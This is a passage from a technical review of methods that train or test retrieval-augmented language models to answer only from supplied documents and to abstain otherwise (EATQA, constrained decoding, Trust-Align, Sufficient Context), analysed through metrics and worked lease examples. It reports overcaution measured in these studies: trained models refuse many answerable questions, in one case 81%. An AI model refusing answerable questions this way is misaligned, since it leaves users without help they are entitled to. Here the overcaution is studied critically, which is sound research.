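| RHO | 59.4 | 43.2 | 64.2 | 45.9 |
| EATQA | 61.8 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 48.1 |

EATQA had the best score in every column. It beat plain Llama 2 by 3.6 to 4.6 points on MultiRC and by 3.0 on QASPER, and Du and Zhao report that its lead was statistically significant over five runs. They list four other datasets as benchmarks, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but give no results for them.

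The larger EATQA model also scored 2 points above PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on MultiRC, but the two scores may not measure the same thing. MultiRC gives each question a list of possible answers, several of which may be correct. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tests that includes MultiRC, defines exact match as getting a question's whole set of options right. Du and Zhao say they gave credit for generating any one of the reference answers exactly, which is a different and probably easier test. However, their description may be inaccurate, since the scores for all the models fall in a similar range.

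All MultiRC questions are answerable, because the instructions to the question writers required it. The improvement on MultiRC shows that EATQA helped Llama 2 combine information from different sentences, but it doesn't show whether EATQA helped the model abstain.

### Which parts of the method helped

To find out which parts mattered, Du and Zhao removed one at a time and tested the models on MultiRC again.

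| Version | Exact match, 7B | Exact match, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EATQA | 61.8 | 65.6 |
| Without question reconstruction | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| Without evidence generation | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| Without the KL term | 61.0 | 64.6 |
| Plain Llama 2 | 57.2 | 62.0 |

Question reconstruction helped the most, though removing any one part lowered the score by only 0.8 to 1.6 points. The comparison for the KL term is less direct because the model without it wrote evidence before answering from it. The model with the KL term did slightly better without writing evidence first.

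No version used only the question-answering task. Du and Zhao also don't say whether plain Llama 2 had been trained on MultiRC. If it had not, some of the gap between the first and last rows could come from ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset.

Training on all three tasks also made the models somewhat better at finding evidence, raising evidence F1 from 59.8 to 63.4 for the smaller model and from 62.7 to 65.6 for the larger one. When Du and Zhao sorted questions into 50 groups by answer score, the groups with better answers also had better evidence and better reconstructed questions. They take this as support for learning the tasks together, but the same pattern would appear if some questions were easier than others, even if the tasks didn't help one another.

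The EATQA paper also claims that the method handles long documents better. On four groups of increasingly long MultiRC texts, EATQA's F1 gains were 2.2, 1.2, 3.5 and 1.5 points, with no steady trend. The longest group averaged only 726 in length, far shorter than a research paper or most leases.

### When memory fails

Du and Zhao's main evidence about hallucination comes from asking each model the same questions with and without the document. If a model answers a question correctly only with the document, it presumably got the answer from the document. For the questions a model fails without the document, they treat a higher success rate with it as a reduction in hallucination.

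| | Llama 2 | EATQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the document | 34.8% | 37.1% |
| Correct with the document, if correct without it | 88.8% | 85.8% |
| Correct with the document, if wrong without it | 48.7% | 52.2% |

The last row shows the improvement they emphasize. But EATQA also did worse on questions that it could answer from memory. Overall accuracy combines the two groups according to their size:

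- Llama 2: 0.348 × 88.8% + 0.652 × 48.7% = 62.7%
- EATQA: 0.371 × 85.8% + 0.629 × 52.2% = 64.7%

The net gain is therefore about 2 points. Du and Zhao do not name the dataset or model size for this test, and these totals match neither pair of exact-match scores on MultiRC.

The rows also cover different questions, because each model's memory determines which group a question belongs to. EATQA answered 2.3 percentage points more questions from memory. If it could still recall everything Llama 2 could, but got only 40% of the additional questions right with the document, those questions would account for the entire fall from 88.8% to 85.8%. A fairer test would sort the questions once, using plain Llama 2, and then score both models on the same two groups.

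The larger limitation is that the test counts guesses, misreadings and abstentions alike as failures, so a higher success rate doesn't show what happens when a model fails. Du and Zhao do not report how often the model abstains.

EATQA might even encourage over-answering. Every training example in a dataset such as MultiRC pairs a question with an answer and some evidence, so the model is never trained on a case where it should find no evidence.

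### Learning that no paragraph is evidence

QASPER could have provided the missing test. Dasigi and colleagues include unanswerable questions and score them separately, but Du and Zhao report only an overall F1. A tenth of the questions are unanswerable, so a model could gain 3 points overall by correctly abstaining on an additional 30% of them. It could also gain 3 points by answering the other questions better without ever abstaining, and the published score doesn't distinguish between the two.

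Dasigi and colleagues tried a simpler kind of evidence training in 2021. Their model, a version of Longformer designed for long documents, wrote an answer and classified each paragraph as evidence or not. For an unanswerable question, the correct label for every paragraph was "not evidence". The table gives F1 scores on the test set.

| Model | Answer copied from the paper | Answer in other words | Unanswerable | Overall |
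|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.9 | 7.4 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| Full paper | 31.0 | 15.8 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| Full paper, with evidence training | 30.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| People (lower bound) | 58.9 | 39.7 | 69.4 | 60.9 |

Evidence training raised the score on unanswerable questions by almost 19 points but slightly lowered the scores on answerable ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model abstaining more often in general. When Dasigi and colleagues examined 55 poor answers to answerable questions, about a third were unnecessary abstentions.

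The question-only model probably owes its high score on unanswerable questions to frequent abstention.

A further experiment supports EATQA's emphasis on evidence. When the same Longformer model received only the paragraphs that annotators had marked as evidence, its score on copied answers rose from about 30 to 54.2, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right paragraphs. For unanswerable questions, this setup reveals that the model should abstain, because it receives no evidence.

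EATQA generates its evidence as text and has no obvious way to indicate that it found none. Adding unanswerable questions with "no evidence" as the target would be a natural extension, but it would need a different filter.

### Forcing the model to copy its evidence

Constrained hybrid decoding, a method published in September 2026, guarantees that the evidence a model quotes is in the document. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They designed it for aircraft maintenance, where a small change to an approved instruction can be dangerous.

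The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. From then on, the system allows only tokens that continue a passage copied from the document, or a closing bracket that ends the quotation. It does this by changing the logit of every possible next token *v*:

- if *v* continues the copied passage or closes the bracket, its logit stays the same;
- otherwise, its logit becomes −∞, which gives it a probability of zero.

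After writing "[60" for the tenant, the model could continue with "days" or close the bracket, but it couldn't write "months" unless "60 months" also appeared in the lease. It couldn't quote "30 days" at all.

Signé and colleagues tested the method on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each test, between 98.1% and 100% of the quotations matched the document. Without the constraint, between 37.1% and 96.4% of the same models' quotations matched. The few failures with the constraint seem to have occurred when a model produced the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token, so the system did not switch to copying.

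The constraint had a mixed effect on answer quality. On medical questions, it raised exact match for two of the three models, from 33.4% to 37.9% and from 30.9% to 41.5%, but slightly lowered it for the third. It also slowed the models down, from 1.6 to 2.5 seconds per answer on long medical documents without the constraint to 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with it.

This addresses a weakness of EATQA, which gives the user no evidence, and goes further than the copying method by Xu and colleagues, which replaced a generated answer with a span only after the model had finished generating it. But "[60 days]" still satisfies the constraint. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still decides which words to quote and whether they answer the question. The model can also write "30 days" outside the brackets, where the constraint does not apply.

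Unlike Du and Zhao, they tested questions without answers. They used 1,420 SQuAD 2.0 questions about aviation and space, 24.6% of them unanswerable, and told the models to reply "No answer" when the document did not contain enough information. One version of the test gave the model a single passage, and the other added four distracting ones.

They report F1 scores of at least 0.88 and describe the models' ability to abstain as strong. However, those scores count answering an answerable question as the success, and a system that never abstained would score 0.86. Readers can calculate the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered anyway from the reported accuracy and recall.

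| Model | One passage, free quotation | One passage, forced copying | Five passages, free quotation | Five passages, forced copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 59% | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 46% | 50% | 49% |

Forced copying never reduced over-answering by more than about a point, and it made Mistral-Nemo noticeably worse. The choice to answer or decline usually comes before the opening bracket, so a rule that applies only inside the brackets is unlikely to change it. With distracting passages, all three models answered about half or more of the questions they should have declined, and nearly every quotation they gave was copied exactly from the documents.

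## Trust-Align: training a model to prefer refusal

Trust-Align uses preference pairs to teach a model when to abstain, which forcing it to quote accurately does not do. When the documents lack the answer, the preferred reply is an abstention and the rejected one is an invented answer. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built about 19,000 pairs and proposed a measure called Trust-Score to judge the results.

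They apply the document-only standard and also require every statement to cite its supporting documents by number. They call abstention "refusal", and the model must always express it with the same sentence, an apology followed by "I couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results".

### Deciding which questions have an answer

Each question comes with a list of gold claims, the facts that a full answer should contain. Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if at least one gold claim follows from the documents. Otherwise, the model should abstain.

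Under this rule, a question counts as answerable even if the document contains only some of the gold claims. Suppose the tenant asks how to end the lease, and the gold claims are that notice must be in writing and that the notice period is 30 days. If a copy contains only the first claim, the preferred reply gives that claim and doesn't mention that the notice period is missing. The training therefore covers complete abstentions but not partial ones.

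TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, checks whether retrieved passages support the gold answer. Matching words alone would count too many questions as answerable, raising the number of answerable test questions from 610 to 779 out of 948 on one dataset and from 295 to 586 out of 1,000 on another. For example, one question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the gold answer is 38. A retrieved passage that mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail contains that number but doesn't support the answer.

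### Building the pairs

Song and colleagues built the training data in five steps:

1. **Questions:** They took about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA (ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers), QAMPARI (questions answered by a list of names) and ELI5 (questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five"). They favoured topics that a language model rated as hard to answer without looking anything up.
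2. **Documents:** They retrieved 100 passages for each question and picked five that together covered the gold claims as well as all 100 did.
3. **Variations:** They combined relevant and irrelevant passages in different ways. For the unanswerable versions, they chose passages that resembled the supporting ones but entailed no gold claim. This produced about 70,000 combinations of a question and documents.
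4. **Preferred replies:** GPT-4 joined the supported gold claims into a natural answer, and a program added the smallest set of citations it could find that covered them. Unanswerable versions received the fixed apology.
5. **Rejected replies:** They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets, had it answer all 70,000 combinations, and looked for mistakes.

The third step removes two shortcuts found in earlier datasets. A model can't rely on clues in the question's wording, because the same question can appear with and without its evidence. It also can't rely on obvious mismatches between question and passage, because the unhelpful passages resemble the helpful ones.

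### Choosing the worst mistakes

The fine-tuned Llama model made at least one mistake in 40,985 of its 69,503 replies. Song and colleagues sorted the mistakes into five types, which can overlap, and gave each a weight.

| Error | Replies | Weight | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-responsiveness (over-answering) | 13,067 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Unwarranted refusal (over-abstention) | 8,786 | 0.50 | 1 |
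| Inaccurate claims | 14,783 | 0.40 | 1 − answer F1 |
| Overcitation (redundant citations) | 12,656 | 0.34 | 1 − citation precision |
| Improper citation (citations that don't support the statement) | 9,592 | 0.26 | 1 − citation recall |

A reply's severity is the weighted sum of its errors' sizes. An answer with no correct claims and worthless citations can reach 0.40 + 0.34 + 0.26 = 1.0, twice the severity of an unwarranted refusal. Song and colleagues ranked the replies to answerable and unanswerable questions by severity and kept the worst half of each group.

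This ranking may have done very little for unanswerable questions. The published counts put over-answering in a separate group, so every such reply seems to have a severity of 0.5. A reply of "30 days" and a page of invented lease terms would then get the same score.

Training on more pairs did not always help. Training Llama-3-8B on only the worst quarter of the replies raised its Trust-Score from 55.0 to 57.7 on QAMPARI and from 44.9 to 47.6 on ELI5, and barely changed it on ASQA.

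### Direct preference optimization

Song and colleagues trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier preference methods usually trained a separate model to score replies, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO adjusts the language model's probabilities directly, without a scoring model.

Let *x* be the question and documents, *r⁺* the preferred reply and *r⁻* the rejected one. The model in training gives a reply the probability π(r | x), and a frozen copy from before DPO gives it π_ref(r | x). The loss for one pair is

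L = −log σ( β [ log (π(r⁺ | x) / π_ref(r⁺ | x)) − log (π(r⁻ | x) / π_ref(r⁻ | x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). With a larger β, smaller changes are enough to lower the loss, which keeps the model closer to where it started. Song and colleagues set β to 0.5.

For the incomplete lease, *r⁺* is the apology and *r⁻* might be "The notice period is 30 days". Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of *r⁺* and halves the probability of *r⁻*, the bracket becomes ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39. Multiplying by β gives 0.69, and σ of that is 0.67. The loss falls to −ln 0.67, or 0.41.

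The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would fall just as far if the apology became half as likely and "30 days" became an eighth as likely. The lost probability would then go to other replies, which could include "The notice period is 60 days."

### Trust-Score

Trust-Score is the mean of three F1 scores, for grounded refusals (GR), answer correctness (AC) and grounded citations (GC):

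Trust-Score = (F1_GR + F1_AC + F1_GC) / 3

#### Grounded refusals

F1_GR is itself the average of two F1 scores. One is for abstention, and is the score Slobodkin and colleagues used with their probes. The other is for answering. Its precision is the share of answered questions that were answerable, and its recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answered.

On ASQA, with 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable test questions, a system that always answers scores 78.3 for answering and 0 for abstaining, so its F1_GR is 39.2. A system that always abstains has an F1_GR of 26.3.

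#### Answer correctness

Song and colleagues calculate an answer's recall using only the gold claims that the documents support, whereas ordinary recall uses all the gold claims, wherever the model got them. They add up these recalls for the answerable questions that the model answered. Dividing the total by the number of questions the model answered, answerable or not, gives a precision, P_AC, and dividing it by the number of answerable questions gives a recall, R_AC. F1_AC is the harmonic mean of the two.

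Suppose the tenant asks two questions about the incomplete lease. The first, about moving out, has four gold claims, and the lease contains two of them. The second asks for the notice period, and its only gold claim is missing from the lease. One system uses only the lease, so it gives two claims for the first question and abstains on the second. Another system also uses its memory and gives all five claims correctly.

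| | Lease only | Lease and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recall, first question | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| Ordinary recall, second question | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| **Average ordinary recall** | **0.25** | **1.00** |
| Calibrated recall, first question | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| P_AC | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| R_AC | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| **F1_AC** | **1.00** | **0.67** |

The system that goes beyond the document scores higher on ordinary recall but lower on the calibrated score. The calibrated score penalizes it only for answering the second question, not for the two unsupported claims in its first answer, which only the citation score can detect.

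#### Grounded citations

Citation recall is 1 for a statement if its cited documents, taken together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision penalizes unnecessary citations. A citation scores 0 if its document alone does not entail the statement but the other cited documents together do, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose an answer states that the landlord must return the deposit within 60 days and cites both the deposit clause and the rent clause. Its recall is 1. The deposit clause scores 1 for precision and the rent clause scores 0, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

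If the model instead gives 60 days as the notice period and cites only the deposit clause, recall should be 0. Precision would still be 1 under the printed formula, because no other citation makes this one redundant. The actual calculation was probably stricter, because a baseline that attached one citation to every statement had equally low precision and recall, which the printed formula would not produce.

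The citation score, F1_GC, covers only answered questions, so a model can do well on it by rarely answering. When prompted to abstain where necessary, Llama-3-8B answered 1.5% of the ASQA questions and scored 86.5.

### Results on three datasets

Song and colleagues trained nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them five retrieved passages per question. Trust-Align had a higher Trust-Score than the baselines in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The table compares Trust-Align with prompting and with FRONT, an earlier method that trains a model to find supporting quotations before answering. The prompts included two worked examples and an instruction to abstain when the answer was missing.

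| Trust-Score | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 39.4 | 24.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, FRONT | 56.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Trust-Align | 69.2 | 55.0 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 69.7 | 40.4 | 49.3 |

The next table shows two error rates calculated from the published recall scores. The first figure in each cell is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered, and the second is the share of answerable questions on which it abstained.

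| Over-answering / over-abstention | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0% / 98% | 2% / 92% | 0% / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, FRONT | 98% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Trust-Align | 35% / 32% | 11% / 50% | 10% / 65% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 71% / 4% | 63% / 1% | 54% / 11% |

The untrained Llama model answered 80% of the unanswerable ASQA questions without the instruction, but abstained on nearly everything when given it. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) found other prompts similarly unreliable in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When asked to write notes on each document first, the models abstained on none of the 128 cases that called for abstention. When given worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, they abstained on 32 to 85 of them, depending on the model.

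Trust-Align made Llama-3-8B more selective, but on ELI5 the model mistakenly abstained on almost two thirds of the answerable questions. These mistakes have a limited effect on the score because 79% of the ELI5 test questions are unanswerable. A company whose documents answer most of its users' questions would probably find this model frustrating.

The remaining mistakes were also of a different kind. Song and colleagues took the wrong names that models gave for answerable QAMPARI questions and searched for them in the documents. They found 96% of the trained Llama-3-8B's wrong names there, compared with 89% of GPT-4's and 72% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A name that appears in the documents could still have come from memory, but the result suggests that the trained model makes fewer errors like "30 days" and that most of its remaining errors are like "60 days".

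#### How much the rejected replies add

Ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred replies did almost as well as DPO. For Llama-3-8B, it reached Trust-Scores of 66.5 on ASQA, 51.0 on QAMPARI and 44.8 on ELI5. DPO raised these by 2.8, 4.0 and less than 0.1 points, mostly by improving citations. F1_GR fell slightly on all three datasets, though results for the other models were mixed.

The rejected replies therefore seem to matter less for abstention than the name "preference training" suggests. Most of what the model learned came from seeing good examples of abstention alongside good answers. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies also helped GPT-4o, a much stronger model, raising its Trust-Score from 65.9 to 72.1 on ASQA and from 33.7 to 57.0 on QAMPARI.

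### Questions from other fields

ExpertQA contains questions from specialists in many fields, and Trust-Align did not use it for training. Of its 2,169 test questions, 1,487 are unanswerable from the retrieved passages. The trained Llama-3-8B scored 54.9, compared with 54.7 for GPT-4 and 37.3 for FRONT.

The first two models reached nearly the same score, although they made opposite mistakes. The trained Llama answered 7% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on 62% of the answerable ones. GPT-4 answered 64% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 10% of the answerable ones. The tenant would be safer with the trained Llama, while someone collecting ideas to check later might prefer GPT-4.

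Trust-Score can rise when a model becomes much less useful. Training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on ExpertQA from 41.0 to 49.0, although the trained model refused to answer 81% of the answerable questions.

### Training without unanswerable questions

Song and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions from the training data to test whether learning to cite well would by itself teach a model to abstain. Both retrained models then answered every question in ASQA.

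| Model and training data | Questions answered | F1_AC | F1_GR | F1_GC | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, answerable only | 100% | 51.8 | 39.2 | 77.4 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, both kinds | 65% | 52.5 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, answerable only | 100% | 56.5 | 39.2 | 81.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, both kinds | 56% | 53.9 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 69.2 |

An F1_GR of 39.2 is the score a system gets by always answering. This result makes EATQA's lack of an abstention test more worrying, because a model can learn to support its answers with evidence without learning to refuse when there is none.

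Llama-3-8B's answer score was higher when it was trained without the unanswerable examples, even after calibration. A model that never abstains attempts every answerable question, which raises R_AC by more than its answers to unanswerable questions lower P_AC.

Removing only the pairs that targeted over-answering and over-abstention had a much smaller effect, lowering Llama 2 7B's F1_GR on ASQA from 66.1 to 63.3 and raising it slightly on ELI5. This is probably because ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies had already taught the model to abstain before DPO began.

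### Errors in the labels

A wrong label does more harm in training than in testing, because it trains the model to abstain when it should answer. Some wrong labels come from the list of gold claims. For ELI5, Song and colleagues broke each reference answer into three claims, and acknowledge that these sometimes omit important information.

In one case, a person asks why burns blister and why the wounds stay warm. The reference answer explains that blisters protect the skin underneath, but the only listed claim about blisters is that they form when the second layer of skin is damaged. A document that explained only the protective role would help answer the question but entail none of the listed claims, so the labelling rule would make abstention the preferred reply.

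The entailment check can also miss a correct answer that is worded differently from the gold answer. For short answers, Song and colleagues describe running TRUE only after finding the gold answer's wording in a document. If the gold answer were "30 days" and the lease gave the notice period as "one month", the question would count as unanswerable.

Relabelling the test questions without TRUE preserved the general pattern of results but lowered the trained Llama-3-8B's score from 69.2 to 64.9 on ASQA and from 55.0 to 47.4 on QAMPARI. Neither set of labels is clearly right, since word matching also accepts coincidences such as the 38 miles of trail.

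TRUE's mistakes could also inflate the trained models' scores. The same entailment model helped choose the training documents, label the test questions and score the citations. Song and colleagues argue for using one entailment model throughout to keep the definition consistent. But a model can then raise its score by learning TRUE's errors, and only a separate check, ideally by people, would reveal this.

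### One sentence for every abstention

Every preferred abstention uses the same sentence, and the prompt allows no further explanation. A program can therefore count abstentions by looking for text close to that sentence. This also means the model could learn a narrow habit of starting with "I apologize" under one particular prompt.

The model must have learned something about the documents too. On ASQA, the trained Llama-3-8B abstained on 65% of unanswerable questions and 32% of answerable ones, and a fixed habit alone could not produce that gap. But the published scores for the trained models all come from prompts that spell out the refusal sentence, so they don't show whether a model would still abstain if a user asked an ordinary question without that instruction, or asked for a different wording.

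The fixed sentence is also unhelpful. It includes no explanation that the lease covers the deposit but not the notice period, and no suggestion that the tenant check for a missing page.

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) later kept this convention in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. They used Trust-Align's questions for reward-based training and credited an abstention only if it closely matched the same sentence. A reply such as "The lease does not give a notice period" could therefore receive no reward for abstaining.

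### Later systems and newer models

Trust-Score has stayed in use longer than the models it first ranked. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) used it to evaluate a method for writing answers and citations together. Sim and colleagues used it to compare ordinary models with versions that reason before answering. With prompting alone, the reasoning versions scored higher in eight of nine comparisons, with the largest improvement in recognizing unanswerable questions.

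*CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The first reads the documents and lists the claims they support, with the relevant documents beside each claim. The second writes an answer from this list. If the list is empty, the system abstains.

When both methods used Qwen-2.5-7B to write answers, CAGE outscored Trust-Align on ASQA (72.1 to 68.3), ExpertQA (61.6 to 52.5) and ELI5 (48.7 to 45.0). However, CAGE used the newer and larger Qwen3.5-9B to make the list. When Qwen-2.5-7B also made the list, CAGE's score on ELI5 fell to 44.0, slightly below Trust-Align's.

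Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the separate list, the two models had F1_GR scores of 61.5 and 64.6 on ASQA, about the same as GPT-4's 61.9 in the original study. Some of this apparent lack of progress may be due to the labels, because a stronger model can find answers that the entailment model or the gold claims miss.

Adding the list raised F1_GR to 70.1 for both models. The scores are identical because the first model alone determines when to abstain. The change also removed some good answers, lowering F1_AC on ExpertQA from 46.7 to 32.9 for GPT-5.5 and from 47.7 to 36.7 for Claude. Yan and colleagues report that the first model loses the supporting evidence in about 15% of cases, and the writer cannot recover it.

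## Sufficient Context: checking the document before answering

A system can decide whether to abstain before it writes anything, as CAGE does when its first model finds no supported claims. Trust-Align makes this decision for its training questions by comparing the documents with gold claims, but a question that a tenant has just typed has no gold claims. Joren and colleagues defined sufficient context so that a program can check for it using only the question and the document.

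### A definition without a gold answer

The context C of a question Q is sufficient if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

A plausible answer must be the right kind of thing, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. "60 days" is the right kind of answer for a notice period, but nothing in the incomplete lease makes it plausible, so that lease is insufficient. Joren and colleagues also count a context as insufficient if it is inconclusive or contradictory, or if it lacks specialized knowledge that the question requires.

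A highly relevant text can still be insufficient to answer a question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is on the right subject but doesn't include the laboratory's name.

An entailment model such as TRUE, by contrast, needs a proposed answer to check. A context that supports that answer must be sufficient, but a context can also be sufficient without supporting the gold answer. Suppose a dataset lists the notice period as 30 days, but the tenant's lease sets it at 45. The lease clearly answers the question, even though it doesn't entail the gold answer. The same mismatch occurs when two people share a name and the document describes the wrong one.

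Because the definition doesn't use the gold answer, it can be applied to live questions, and mistakes in a dataset's answers don't affect the label. But a sufficient context can contain false information, so a lease that misprints the notice period still counts as sufficient.

### Connecting facts and resolving ambiguity

Some questions require several facts, and the context has to supply the links between them. A document that says only that Bob's mother comes from New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. The document would be sufficient if it also said that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

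An ambiguous question can still have a sufficient context. For example, the question "What sport does Mia play?" is ambiguous if the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because the system can answer for either Mia. By the same reasoning, a lease that sets 30 days' notice for monthly tenants and 60 for yearly ones would be sufficient for a tenant who asks about notice without saying which kind of contract they have.

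The context can also be ambiguous. If the question is what country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France.

That last step uses a fact about railways that isn't in the text. So under this definition, the system can use some background knowledge, but it can't infer connections that the context doesn't contain. Reasonable people could draw this line elsewhere, and many would have assumed from the start that "Paris" meant Paris, France.

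### The automatic rater

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, choosing difficult cases in which the context often named the right person or thing without answering the question. They then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels.

The best rater in *Sufficient Context* was Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt that included one worked example. Under this prompt, the model has to break the question into smaller ones that cover any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answer them in turn, explain its conclusion, and output 1 for sufficient context or 0 for insufficient context. The question in the worked example is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the references, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated until 2001, so the label is 1.

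The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Needs a gold answer | Accuracy | Sufficient contexts rejected | Insufficient contexts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 of 62 | 4 of 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 8 of 62 | 7 of 53 |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rater | No | 87.8% | 4 of 62 | 10 of 53 |
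| TRUE | Yes | 82.6% | 17 of 62 | 3 of 53 |
| Searching the text for the gold answer | Yes | 80.9% | 15 of 62 | 7 of 53 |

TRUE rejected more than a quarter of the sufficient contexts, which adds to the concern about the labels it produced for Trust-Align.

The rater was tested on only 115 cases, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Accuracy also depends on the questions. When Jain and Garimella later ran the same kind of prompt on GPT-4o, it was right on only 59.5% of cases in the full version of MuSiQue, where half of the questions are unanswerable variants of the other half.

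FLAMe is cheaper to run but accepts only short inputs, so Joren and colleagues split each context into 1,600-token chunks and called the whole context sufficient if any one chunk was. This method can miss an answer that depends on facts in two different chunks. Their printed prompt for FLAMe also swaps the two definitions, defining "sufficient" to mean that the documents are not sufficient. Since FLAMe was right in 87.8% of cases, this is probably a misprint, or else the model relied on the label names.

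*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* reports a test of the same prompt on newer models. Each test item pairs a sufficient case with an insufficient one from the same source. A method earns a point for ranking the sufficient case higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784, and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.540. Luna's score somewhat understates its ability because it answered only yes or no, which produced ties on 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

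A purpose-built scorer called RINSE reached 0.837 and took 36.5 milliseconds per question. It adds up three signals:

- whether the passages cover every part of the question;
- whether an extractive reader prefers some span to its no-answer option;
- how far a small model's hidden state lies along a direction associated with sufficiency.

On SQuAD 2.0, however, Luna beat it 0.799 to 0.684, so the slower check by a large model may be better for a document like the lease, which contains a tempting wrong answer.

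### Why finding the right document is a poor substitute

Many benchmarks list the documents that answer each question, so one way to label a context with less work is to call it insufficient if the search found none of those documents. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) showed in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* that this shortcut becomes less reliable as search improves.

The experiment used RECOR, a set of conversations, and four search systems of increasing quality. In one conversation, a user asked why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. The search returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts specifically with D-glucose, which answers the question, but the benchmark listed a different document as the right one. The shortcut of checking only whether the search returned the listed document would mark an abstention as correct and the right answer as wrong.

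A judge model found that 28% of the contexts without a listed document still contained the answer with the weakest search system, and 72% with the strongest. The judge may have accepted too many contexts, but Kochergin and Konovalov also had Qwen3-4B answer from the contexts found by the three weaker systems. It answered correctly for 62–67% of the contexts judged sufficient and 23–30% of those judged insufficient, compared with 1% when it had no documents.

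### What documents did to the models of 2024

Joren and colleagues used their rater on three datasets: FreshQA, which pairs questions whose answers change over time with hand-picked web pages; HotpotQA, which has Wikipedia questions that often need two articles; and the answerable part of MuSiQue. The rater labeled 77.4% of FreshQA's contexts sufficient, but only about 45% of those in the other two. Even a dataset of nominally answerable questions can therefore contain many contexts that are insufficient to answer them.

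Models abstained less when they received documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident.

Some of this fall is expected, because retrieval gives models documents they can answer from. Gemini's 100% abstention rate was on FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to abstain. A system that abstained on exactly the insufficient contexts there would also have gone from 100% to about 23%, so the rates matter less than which questions the models answered.

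The models did poorly when the context was insufficient, especially the smaller ones. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma 2 27B answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder. But harder questions alone probably don't explain a rise this large.

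The next table shows how often each model was correct with sufficient and insufficient contexts.

| Correct: sufficient / insufficient | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

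Better search alone would not have fixed these systems, because even the large models failed to correctly answer between a tenth and a third of the questions when the context was sufficient. More surprisingly, Joren and colleagues report that the three large models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

#### Correct answers from insufficient contexts

They read through such answers and found several explanations:

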